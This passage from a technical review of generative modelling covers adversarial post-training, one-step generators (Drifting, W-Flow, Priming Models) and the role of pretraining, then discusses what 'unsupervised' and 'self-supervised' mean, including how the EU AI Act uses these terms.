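Sampling over many steps takes even more compute for video, because each step processes many frames. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) turned a pretrained video diffusion model into a one-step generator in two stages, summarised in *SeedVR2* (2025). The first stage distils the model with a fixed target for each noise input, which gives adversarial training a working one-step generator to start from. The second trains that generator with the non-saturating GAN loss. The discriminator starts as a copy of the diffusion network, with extra attention blocks that produce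 its score. An approximate R₁ penalty stabilises training without differentiating a gradient a second time. *SeedVR2* used the same approach to restore damaged video in one step.

Yu and colleagues tested four-step students of Wan2.1, a text-to-video model. The student with 1.3 billion parameters scored 84.70 on VBench, an automated test of video quality and prompt following, more than its 50-step teacher. Training without the teacher's samples lowered the score to 82.20. With a larger model, MiniMax-H3, people preferred DMAD's student to a four-step DMD2 student in 79.1 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties.

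Much of a fast generator's ability seems to come from its pretraining. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) froze a diffusion model's convolutional layers, which held 85.8 per cent of its parameters, and trained the rest with a GAN loss. This produced a good one-step generator, and training was stable with little mode collapse. According to *NitroFusion*, adversarial distillation can still be unstable and reduce diversity, even when the student starts from a pretrained model, because a discriminator that learns too quickly gives the student little useful feedback.

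### Adding a discriminator without saving steps

Researchers also add an adversarial loss for reasons other than faster sampling. In September 2026, Lin, Zhang and colleagues tested whether it could improve DeCo and PixelGen, two already trained text-to-image diffusion models that generate pixels directly, without reducing their number of sampling steps. They kept the original loss and added a discriminator to judge the network's prediction of the clean image. They left out the noisiest inputs, for which that prediction isn't yet a meaningful picture.

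Each control model started from the same checkpoint and continued training on the same data for the same number of steps, without the discriminator:

| Model | Prompt following, without / with GAN loss | Recall, without / with GAN loss |
|---|---|---|
| DeCo | 81.6 / 83.3 | 0.361 / 0.406 |
| PixelGen | 78.4 / 80.8 | 0.319 / 0.403 |

DeCo's FID also improved, from 33.27 to 28.59. Recall rose even though adversarial training usually risks reducing coverage. Lin and colleagues found no sign of copying, since the generated images were no closer to the training set than before. The controls rule out extra training steps as the explanation, but not extra compute, because the discriminator adds compute to each step.

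The improvement came largely from fine detail. In natural photographs, power falls with spatial frequency f roughly as f^−α, so a smaller α means relatively more fine detail. The exponent was 2.59 for DeCo's control, 2.24 with the GAN loss and about 2.19 for real photographs. Ordinary sharpening tuned to add the same amount of detail lowered FID only to 32.3. A perceptual loss also added detail, but it washed out the colours and worsened FID to 34.1.

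Two latent diffusion models, PixArt-α and SANA, showed no comparable improvement. Lin and colleagues argue that a frozen decoder limits how much a latent model can change fine detail. This explanation can't hold for every latent model, because Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, improved the latent model SiT with a different adversarial loss. Their discriminator assigns a number to each noisy image and learns to make that number rise along real velocities and fall along generated ones. The generator then learns to produce velocities that make the number rise.

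Ten more epochs of training with an adversarial loss lowered SiT's FID without guidance from 8.26 to 3.63. Ten more epochs of ordinary flow matching left it at 8.64. For JiT, a pixel-based model, the adversarial loss lowered FID from 7.17 to 3.57, while the control got worse. The gains were smaller with guidance, probably because guidance corrects some of the same faults. SiT's best FID improved from 2.06 to 1.53, and JiT's only from 1.86 to 1.80.

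"Continuous Adversarial Flow Models" also reports that a smaller model trained from scratch with the adversarial loss improved more slowly than one trained with flow matching for the same number of epochs. Each generator update takes more compute with the adversarial loss, since the discriminator needs several updates of its own. Both losses have the same ideal solution, so it makes sense to start with flow matching, which takes less compute, and switch to the adversarial loss when the remaining errors matter.

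### Drifting Models and W-Flow

Distribution matching can also train a generator from random weights, without a discriminator. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with one-step generators called Drifting Models. For each generated image, the program takes a weighted average of real images and subtracts a weighted average of generated ones, giving closer images more weight. It moves the generated image by this difference and trains the generator to output the result. The update resembles DMD's, except that the averages come from a batch of examples instead of two denoising networks.

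When the generated and real distributions match, the averages cancel and the images stop moving. The subtraction is essential, since in a test with a small model, FID was 8.46 with both averages and 177.14 with the real images alone. The best Drifting Model reached an FID of 1.54 in a latent space and 1.61 in pixels, after 1,280 epochs.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the weighted averages with optimal transport in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*. Optimal transport matches a whole batch of generated images with a batch of real ones so that the total squared distance between their features is as small as possible. Suppose the generated features are 0 and 1 and the real ones are 2 and 5. If each generated feature moved to its nearest real one, both would go to 2. Optimal transport sends 0 to 2 and 1 to 5, so neither real image is left out. The total squared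 distance is 20, compared with 26 for the reverse matching. This method, W-Flow, reached an FID of 1.29.

### What denoising contributes

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, provided the most direct test of pretraining by putting a denoising stage before this kind of distribution matching. In the first stage of their Priming Models, the network restores images at one fixed noise level:

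$$x_s=(1-s)\,y+s\,\varepsilon,\qquad s=0.8$$

The image keeps a fifth of its strength, and the network learns to predict y in one pass, without a noise schedule or sampler. In the second stage, the network turns pure noise directly into an image. Frozen encoders convert batches of real and generated images into features. An optimal transport loss then pulls the generated features towards the real ones and pushes them away from each other, without using a discriminator.

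The first stage alone makes a poor generator, since its images from pure noise are themselves noisy. They become clean within 1,250 updates of the second stage. After 25,000 updates, Park and colleagues compared their models with the two from-scratch methods, recalculating everyone's FID with the same software:

| One-step model | FID | Average over five feature spaces | Training compute (10¹⁸ FLOPs) |
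|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting, large | 1.61 | 12.59 | 1,476 |
| W-Flow, extra large | 1.33 | 11.07 | 3,744 |
| Priming, large, 80 epochs of denoising | 1.27 | 8.94 | 151 |
| Priming, large, 160 epochs of denoising | 1.19 | 7.10 | 239 |

The best Priming Model used about a sixth as much compute as Drifting and a sixteenth as much as W-Flow. W-Flow had the highest recall, at 0.674 compared with 0.649. The average over five feature spaces divides each distance by the distance for real validation photographs, so real photographs would score 1. A score of 7.10 is still far from that, even though the FID looks better than that of real photographs.

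Park and colleagues' ablations are better evidence for the effect of pretraining than their comparison with earlier methods, in which they also changed the loss and removed other features, such as classifier-free guidance. With the second stage unchanged, doubling the denoising stage from 80 to 160 epochs lowered FID from 1.47 to 1.38 for the smaller model and from 1.27 to 1.19 for the larger one. With a Fréchet-distance loss in the second stage, extending pretraining from 20 to 160 epochs raised recall from 0.53 to 0.60.

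They also varied the noise level during pretraining, then gave every model 12,500 updates of the second stage:

| Noise level s | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 2.46 | 1.76 | 1.65 | 1.97 | 65.08 |

At s = 1.0, the input is pure noise and contains nothing about the target image, so the network can only learn the average picture of each class. That version did far worse than the others, even though it was pretrained on exactly the kind of input it would later receive. The useful part of pretraining must therefore be learning to recover an image from partial information. Replacing 80 per cent of the image patches with noise also worked, with an FID of 1.87, so pretraining doesn't require Gaussian noise throughout the picture. But the s = 1.0 model may be a worse starting point than an untrained network, because pretraining taught it to ignore the noise, so its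 score isn't a reliable measure of the effect of skipping pretraining.

Park and colleagues explain the benefit with the network's Jacobian, J, a table of how much each feature of a generated image changes when each parameter changes. If v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, one training step with learning rate η changes the features by about

$$\Delta h\approx-\eta\,JJ^{\top}v$$

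Suppose a network has two features and two parameters. The first parameter affects only the first feature, with strength 1, and the second affects only the second feature, with strength 0.1. If v specifies equal changes in both features, the second changes only a hundredth as much as the first. The loss can therefore point in the right direction and still barely change the features. Among models with different pretraining, those whose Jacobians responded more strongly in the directions specified by the loss later had lower FIDs. This is only a correlation across four models, and one of the 13 feature outputs tested didn't follow the pattern.

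Pretraining also helped models follow text prompts. On GenEval, which tests this ability, a one-step Priming Model scored 0.828. A one-step MeanFlow model scored 0.548, and flow matching with 100 steps scored 0.843. The Priming Model in this test was trained on a range of noise levels instead of one.

### Dependence on pretrained encoders

Drifting Models show that a generator doesn't need pretraining, but they still rely on a pretrained encoder to measure how similar images are. Deng and colleagues couldn't get the method to work on ImageNet without one. Pretraining the encoder for 1,280 epochs instead of 192 lowered the generator's FID from 6.30 to 4.28. Fine-tuning the encoder to classify images lowered it to 3.36, but that step used human labels. Drifting worked without an encoder on robot control, where the data have far fewer dimensions.

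Priming Models depend on pretrained encoders in both stages. Part of the denoising loss compares features from pretrained networks, and removing that part raised FID from 1.38 to 2.07. For the second stage, Park and colleagues reused Drifting's encoders. With a different set, FID was 1.65, so the method doesn't depend on one particular set.

A frozen encoder also misses some image flaws, which a generator can learn to produce. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, improved a generator's FID from 3.31 to 2.56 by adding the same pattern of visible noise to every image. When they post-trained another generator to reduce the Fréchet distance in Inception's features, that distance fell by 29.4 per cent between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, but the distance in CLIP's features rose by 8.5 per cent. They reduced the problem by adding an encoder continually trained to amplify the remaining differences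 between real and generated images, which is again adversarial training.

R3GAN was trained from scratch on small ImageNet images without pretrained features, so distribution matching doesn't always need them. Park and colleagues leave open whether their method could also work without them.

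## Does "unsupervised" mean anything if every objective supplies a signal?

Researchers have called GANs, language models and image encoders such as DINOv2 "unsupervised", although all of them learn from a loss. The word still has a workable meaning, which is that nobody annotated the training examples. If it meant that training had no signal, it would describe no method, because even the oldest unsupervised algorithms minimise some quantity.

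### From clustering to self-supervision

k-means, a standard example of unsupervised learning, sorts points into k groups, or clusters. The program picks k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Take the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10, with starting centres at 1 and 2. Only the number 1 is closest to the centre at 1, so the other centre moves to 7, the mean of 2, 9 and 10. The number 2 is now closer to 1 than to 7, so it changes groups, and the centres settle at 1.5 and 9.5. Nobody told the program which numbers belong together, but it did have an objective. The total squared distance from the points to their centres fell from 113 to 1.

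*Deep Learning Research*, part of a draft textbook that Goodfellow co-wrote, describes supervised learning as learning from examples to map one vector to another. It counts generating new examples and judging how likely a point is (density estimation) as unsupervised problems. This usage classifies methods by their goal rather than their training signal, so GANs, diffusion models and language models all qualify as unsupervised.

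The same loss can be described as unsupervised or supervised. GPT-2's next-token loss measures the probability the model assigns to a whole text, so minimizing it is density estimation, but at each position it is also the loss of a classifier choosing among tokens.

Three papers led by Alec Radford show how loosely researchers used the word "unsupervised". The title of the 2015 DCGAN paper, which described a GAN, begins "Unsupervised Representation Learning". OpenAI announced GPT-1 in a post called *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018), although Radford and colleagues had fine-tuned it on labelled examples. The title of the GPT-2 paper calls language models "unsupervised multitask learners" because GPT-2 attempted tasks without labelled examples of them.

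By 2017, some researchers doubted that supervised and unsupervised learning differed mathematically. McAllester's lecture slides, *Unsupervised and Predictive Learning* (2017), describe language modelling as "mathematically a labeling problem" because the next word in a text can be treated as a label for the words before it. The same is true of predicting a photograph's colours from a grey version, or a video's next frame from earlier ones. McAllester therefore took "unsupervised learning" to mean learning from massively available data, and admitted that this was not a mathematical definition.

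At the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2016, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake that was mostly unsupervised learning, with supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He showed the cake again in February 2019 with "self-supervised" in place of "unsupervised", according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019). Hernandez-Garcia's *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) quotes LeCun's explanation on social media that "unsupervised" is "both a loaded and confusing term". The idea hardly changed, since in both versions the machine predicts some part of the data from whatever other parts it has.

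Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning: Generative or Contrastive*, trace the term "self-supervised" to robotics, where engineers used the relations between a robot's sensors to label training data automatically. For example, a laser scanner could detect flat ground ahead, and its readings could serve as labels for training a camera system to do the same. Machine-learning researchers later extended the term to cases where one part of an example supplies the target for another.

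### What counts as supervision?

The simplest position is that "unsupervised" means only that training uses no human annotations. *A Survey on Semi-, Self- and Unsupervised Learning in Image Classification* (Schmarje, Santarossa and colleagues, 2020) defines unsupervised learning as training without any labels. Only what the training program uses counts, so an ImageNet photograph is unlabelled if the program ignores its label. Most unsupervised methods generate their own labels, which makes them self-supervised too, but k-means does not. GPT-1 is semi-supervised in this scheme because it pretrains without labels and then fine-tunes with them.

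This definition is useful in practice because annotation costs money, which limits the amount of data. Liu and colleagues report that one company charged $6.40 per image to outline objects. At that price, annotating ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs would cost about $8 million, and annotating LAION-5B's 5.85 billion images about $37 billion. Class labels cost less than outlines, but at the same price per image, labelling LAION-5B would still cost about 4,500 times as much as labelling ImageNet. The definition is also easy to check, since a developer knows whether the training program reads a file of labels.

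LeCun and Misra agree that these methods need no annotators, but in their Meta AI article they call the term "unsupervised" "ill-defined and misleading" because it suggests that there is no supervision at all. They argue that self-supervised methods use far more feedback than supervised learning does. A rough count supports this. An ImageNet label carries about 10 bits, whereas a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels holds about 1.6 million (8 for each colour value), and a denoiser has to predict all of them. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a passage of 1,000 tokens supplies up to about 15,600 bits.

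However, more feedback is not always more useful. Many of an image's bits describe details too faint to see, while adding a 10-bit class label greatly improved diffusion models' FID.

The argument about feedback also fits GANs less well than it fits prediction. A real-or-fake label carries at most one bit per image, a tenth as much as an ImageNet label. The discriminator's gradient gives the generator much more detailed feedback, covering every pixel, but it doesn't contain a correct image.

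LeCun and Misra still include GANs in their account of self-supervised learning. In that account, the discriminator gives each image a number called an energy, which should be low for images that look right. The generator supplies bad images, and the discriminator learns to give them high energy. They call this a contrastive method, and consider such methods inefficient for images because a picture can go wrong in too many ways for training to cover them all. But they also class BERT's masked-word prediction as contrastive, so using a contrastive method can't be the whole difference between a GAN and BERT.

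Liu and colleagues likewise class GANs as self-supervised, and list their training task as reconstructing a whole image. This describes an ordinary GAN poorly, because its generator never receives an image to reconstruct. It fits BigBiGAN better, because BigBiGAN has an encoder.

Hernandez-Garcia argues that changing "unsupervised" to "self-supervised" only replaced one brand name with another. On this view, all these methods are supervised learning, which has always included more than sorting examples into classes that people assigned. The definition in the published version of Goodfellow's textbook includes targets "collected automatically". Supervised learning also includes regression, which means predicting a number, and denoising with a squared-error loss closely fits that description. Liu and colleagues prefer "self-supervised" but also accept that such learning remains within the supervised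 paradigm.

Hernandez-Garcia then claims more broadly that "purely unsupervised learning is an illusion" because no method can learn without prior assumptions. The argument relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose a program knows whether each of three pictures shows a cat or a dog, and has to classify a fourth. Of the 16 ways to label four pictures, two match the three known labels, one with the fourth picture as a cat and the other with it as a dog. If all 16 are equally likely, every rule is right half the time. A program can do better only if some labellings are more likely than others, for example because similar pictures tend to belong to the same class. k-means similarly assumes that points close together belong together.

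*Rethinking supervised learning* also disputes the comparison with children that often motivates this research. LeCun and Misra point out that small children can recognise any cow after seeing a few drawings. Hernandez-Garcia replies that parents name objects for their children, that a child sees a continuous stream of related views rather than isolated pictures, and that evolution has shaped the brain over millions of years. People are also much worse at recognising upside-down faces than upright ones, which suggests that human vision depends heavily on the examples people have seen.

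The narrower claim is convincing for next-token prediction and denoising, since both have inputs and correct outputs. The broader claim stretches the word "supervised" too far. The assumption that similar pictures belong together can apply to any collection of photographs, whereas a label gives the answer for one photograph and someone has to supply it. If every assumption counts as supervision, all learning is supervised, and the word no longer helps a developer decide whether to hire annotators.

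### Human choices in unlabelled data

Lao (2026), in *Position: Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, keeps the usual definition of "unsupervised" but argues that people also supervise models in ways other than labelling. Photographers put the main object in the middle of the frame, and dataset builders decide which pictures to keep. In Lao's Google Images searches, most results for "tiger" showed the animal centred and in a standard pose, and the handles in results for "cup" often pointed to the right. A model trained on such pictures learns these patterns without labels.

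Researchers also build assumptions into the objective. Contrastive encoders such as MoCo v3 are trained on the assumption that altered copies of a picture show the same thing. This works well on ImageNet, where two crops from a photograph of a dog probably both show the dog. But two crops from a street scene might show a bus and a tree, and the objective would still push their features together. Mirroring a picture is harmless for most objects, but it can change the meaning of a road sign. Lao adds that some useful assumptions come from geometry or motion rather than human habits, and wants researchers to state those too.

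Lao counted how often "unsupervised" and "self-supervised" appeared in paper titles at three large computer-vision conferences, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV, from 2013 to 2025. The count excluded "unsupervised domain adaptation", which is a separate problem. At CVPR, the share of titles with "unsupervised" peaked at nearly 4 per cent in 2021 and fell to about 1 per cent by 2025. The share with "self-supervised" also peaked around 2021, so researchers had not simply switched from one term to the other.

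The wording of titles can change with fashion, so Lao also used a language model to scan the full text of 17,435 CVPR papers. The share that the model classed as unsupervised or self-supervised rose from 10.1 per cent in 2015 to 22.2 per cent in 2021, then fell to 12.9 per cent in 2025.

Lao and three assistants then examined all 287 CVPR papers from 2020 to 2025 with "unsupervised" in the title, and found that a growing share of the methods relied on a pretrained model from outside the paper's own contribution. Much of this reliance was on a few families of model, including DINO, CLIP, MoCo and diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. CLIP is the most awkward case because it learned from captions, so a method built on it may use no labels of its own and still depend on text written by millions of people.

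These counts show that reliance on pretrained models has grown, but not why the word became less common. Lao calls the statistics descriptive and offers several possible reasons. Methods that start from scratch look weak beside those that use large pretrained models, and authors may no longer think unsupervised training worth mentioning in a title. People who use the models may not care how they were trained, or other subjects may have grown faster.

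Lao's evidence that data selection matters comes from simple classifiers trained on the frozen features of DINO encoders. Accuracy on ImageNet improved as the DINO family trained on more pictures centred on one object, but fell when the developers enlarged the training set with more generic pictures. Lao concludes that the objective depends on having one main object in each picture.

The test can't fully support that conclusion, because ImageNet's own pictures are centred on objects. An encoder trained on street scenes might do worse on ImageNet but better at analysing streets. The result does support the weaker claim that an unlabelled dataset is not neutral, since the choice of pictures affected the score even though training used no labels.

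The same point applies to text. Reddit votes determined which pages GPT-2 learned from, although they were not labels and GPT-2 never received them.

### Three definitions and seven methods

The disagreement is easier to follow with separate definitions. A method could count as unsupervised for any of these reasons:

- **No annotator:** the training program uses no labels that people attached to the examples.
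- **No target:** the loss never compares an output with a correct answer for that output.
- **No input-output pair:** the program never uses an input together with an example of a matching output.

The table shows whether each method counts as unsupervised under each definition:

| Method | No annotator | No target | No input-output pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Next-token prediction | Yes | No | No |
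| Unconditional diffusion | Yes | No | No |
| Text-to-image diffusion | Depends on whether captions count | No | No |
| Unconditional GAN | Yes | Generator yes, discriminator no | Generator yes, discriminator no |
| Class-conditional BigGAN | No | Generator yes, discriminator no | No |
| ImageNet classification | No | No | No |

The discriminator fails two of the tests because it is an ordinary classifier. The training program gives real photographs one label and generated pictures another, and the discriminator minimises the same cross-entropy loss as a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs. A person has to look at a picture to label it "cat", while the program can label each picture automatically by its source. A GAN therefore contains supervised learning without an annotator. Because its labels depend on a picture's source, not its content, researchers can reasonably disagree about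 whether they come "from the data itself", as definitions of self-supervised learning usually require.

BigGAN's training data contain input-output pairs but don't give the generator a target for each input. The data pair the class "goldfish" with many photographs of goldfish. However, the generator also receives noise, and no photograph is the correct output for a particular noise input.

Text-to-image diffusion is hard to classify as supervised or unsupervised because the people who wrote its training captions were not working as annotators. Synthetic captions make it even harder to classify.

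Even k-means is harder to classify than its row suggests. It minimises the squared distance between each point and its cluster's centre. If we treat the centre as a compressed copy of the point, this distance is a reconstruction error and the point is its own target. Whether a method has a target can therefore depend on how we describe it.

"No annotator" is the most useful of the three definitions. It matches what researchers meant when they called DCGAN and GPT-1's pretraining unsupervised, and a developer can tell from it what data the method needs. The "no target" definition groups the GAN's generator with k-means, and language models and diffusion models with ImageNet classification, so by that definition the methods that displaced GANs use more supervision than GANs do.

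### Comparisons, credit and law

Calling a method "unsupervised" affects which other methods researchers compare it with. On ImageNet without labels, Li, Katabi and He's RCG method had a far better FID than BigGAN. Both are unsupervised in the ordinary sense, but RCG also relied on MoCo v3 and its assumptions about which changes to a picture matter. Readers who see only the word "unsupervised" could credit the whole difference to the image generator.

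Lao suggests that papers include a short list of such dependencies. Authors would name any pretrained model, state whether they froze or fine-tuned it, and describe its training data. They would also explain how they selected their own data, which changes to an example the model was trained to ignore, and whether anyone tuned the system on the test data. This would take little effort, and it answers Hernandez-Garcia's objection better than a new name would, because if every method relies on assumptions, readers need to know which ones.

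"Unlabelled" correctly describes what StyleGAN's training program received, but the word can obscure how much work people put into a dataset. Paid workers removed statues from StyleGAN's face photographs, web authors wrote LAION's captions, and photographers took the pictures.

The EU's AI Act deals with part of this problem without distinguishing supervised from unsupervised training. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, labelled or not, partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights (Council of the EU, 2024). But developers can meet this requirement by listing the main collections and describing their other sources, so the summary need not identify individual writers or photographers.

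The EU AI Act mentions self-supervision in its definition of a general-purpose AI model. Article 3(63) covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks, "including where" it is "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". The words "including where" make self-supervision an example, not a requirement. Article 3 contains 68 definitions but doesn't define the term. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lists "self-supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning" as typical training methods, which implies that self-supervised and unsupervised learning differ.

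The definition of self-supervision can also affect how a model is classified under the EU AI Act. Recital 98 states that models with at least a billion parameters that learn from a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale should count as general. Next-token prediction is clearly self-supervised. A text-to-image model trained on captions or a GAN with a billion parameters might not qualify, depending on which researcher's definition a lawyer uses.

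The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) avoid this problem by leaving the training method out of the definition. A model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. By the 6ND rule, GPT-3's training took about 3.2 × 10²³, above the threshold. A text-to-image GAN with enough training compute would meet the test just as a diffusion model would. A model that can do only a narrow task, such as enlarging pictures, is not general-purpose even if its training took ten times the threshold.

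The amendments to the Act that the Council of the EU (2026) published change the definition of a safety component and add two definitions of company size, but they leave Article 3(63) unchanged. The European Commission describes its guidelines as non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court could therefore still have to decide what "self-supervision" means, although Article 3(63) lets it classify a model by what the model can do.
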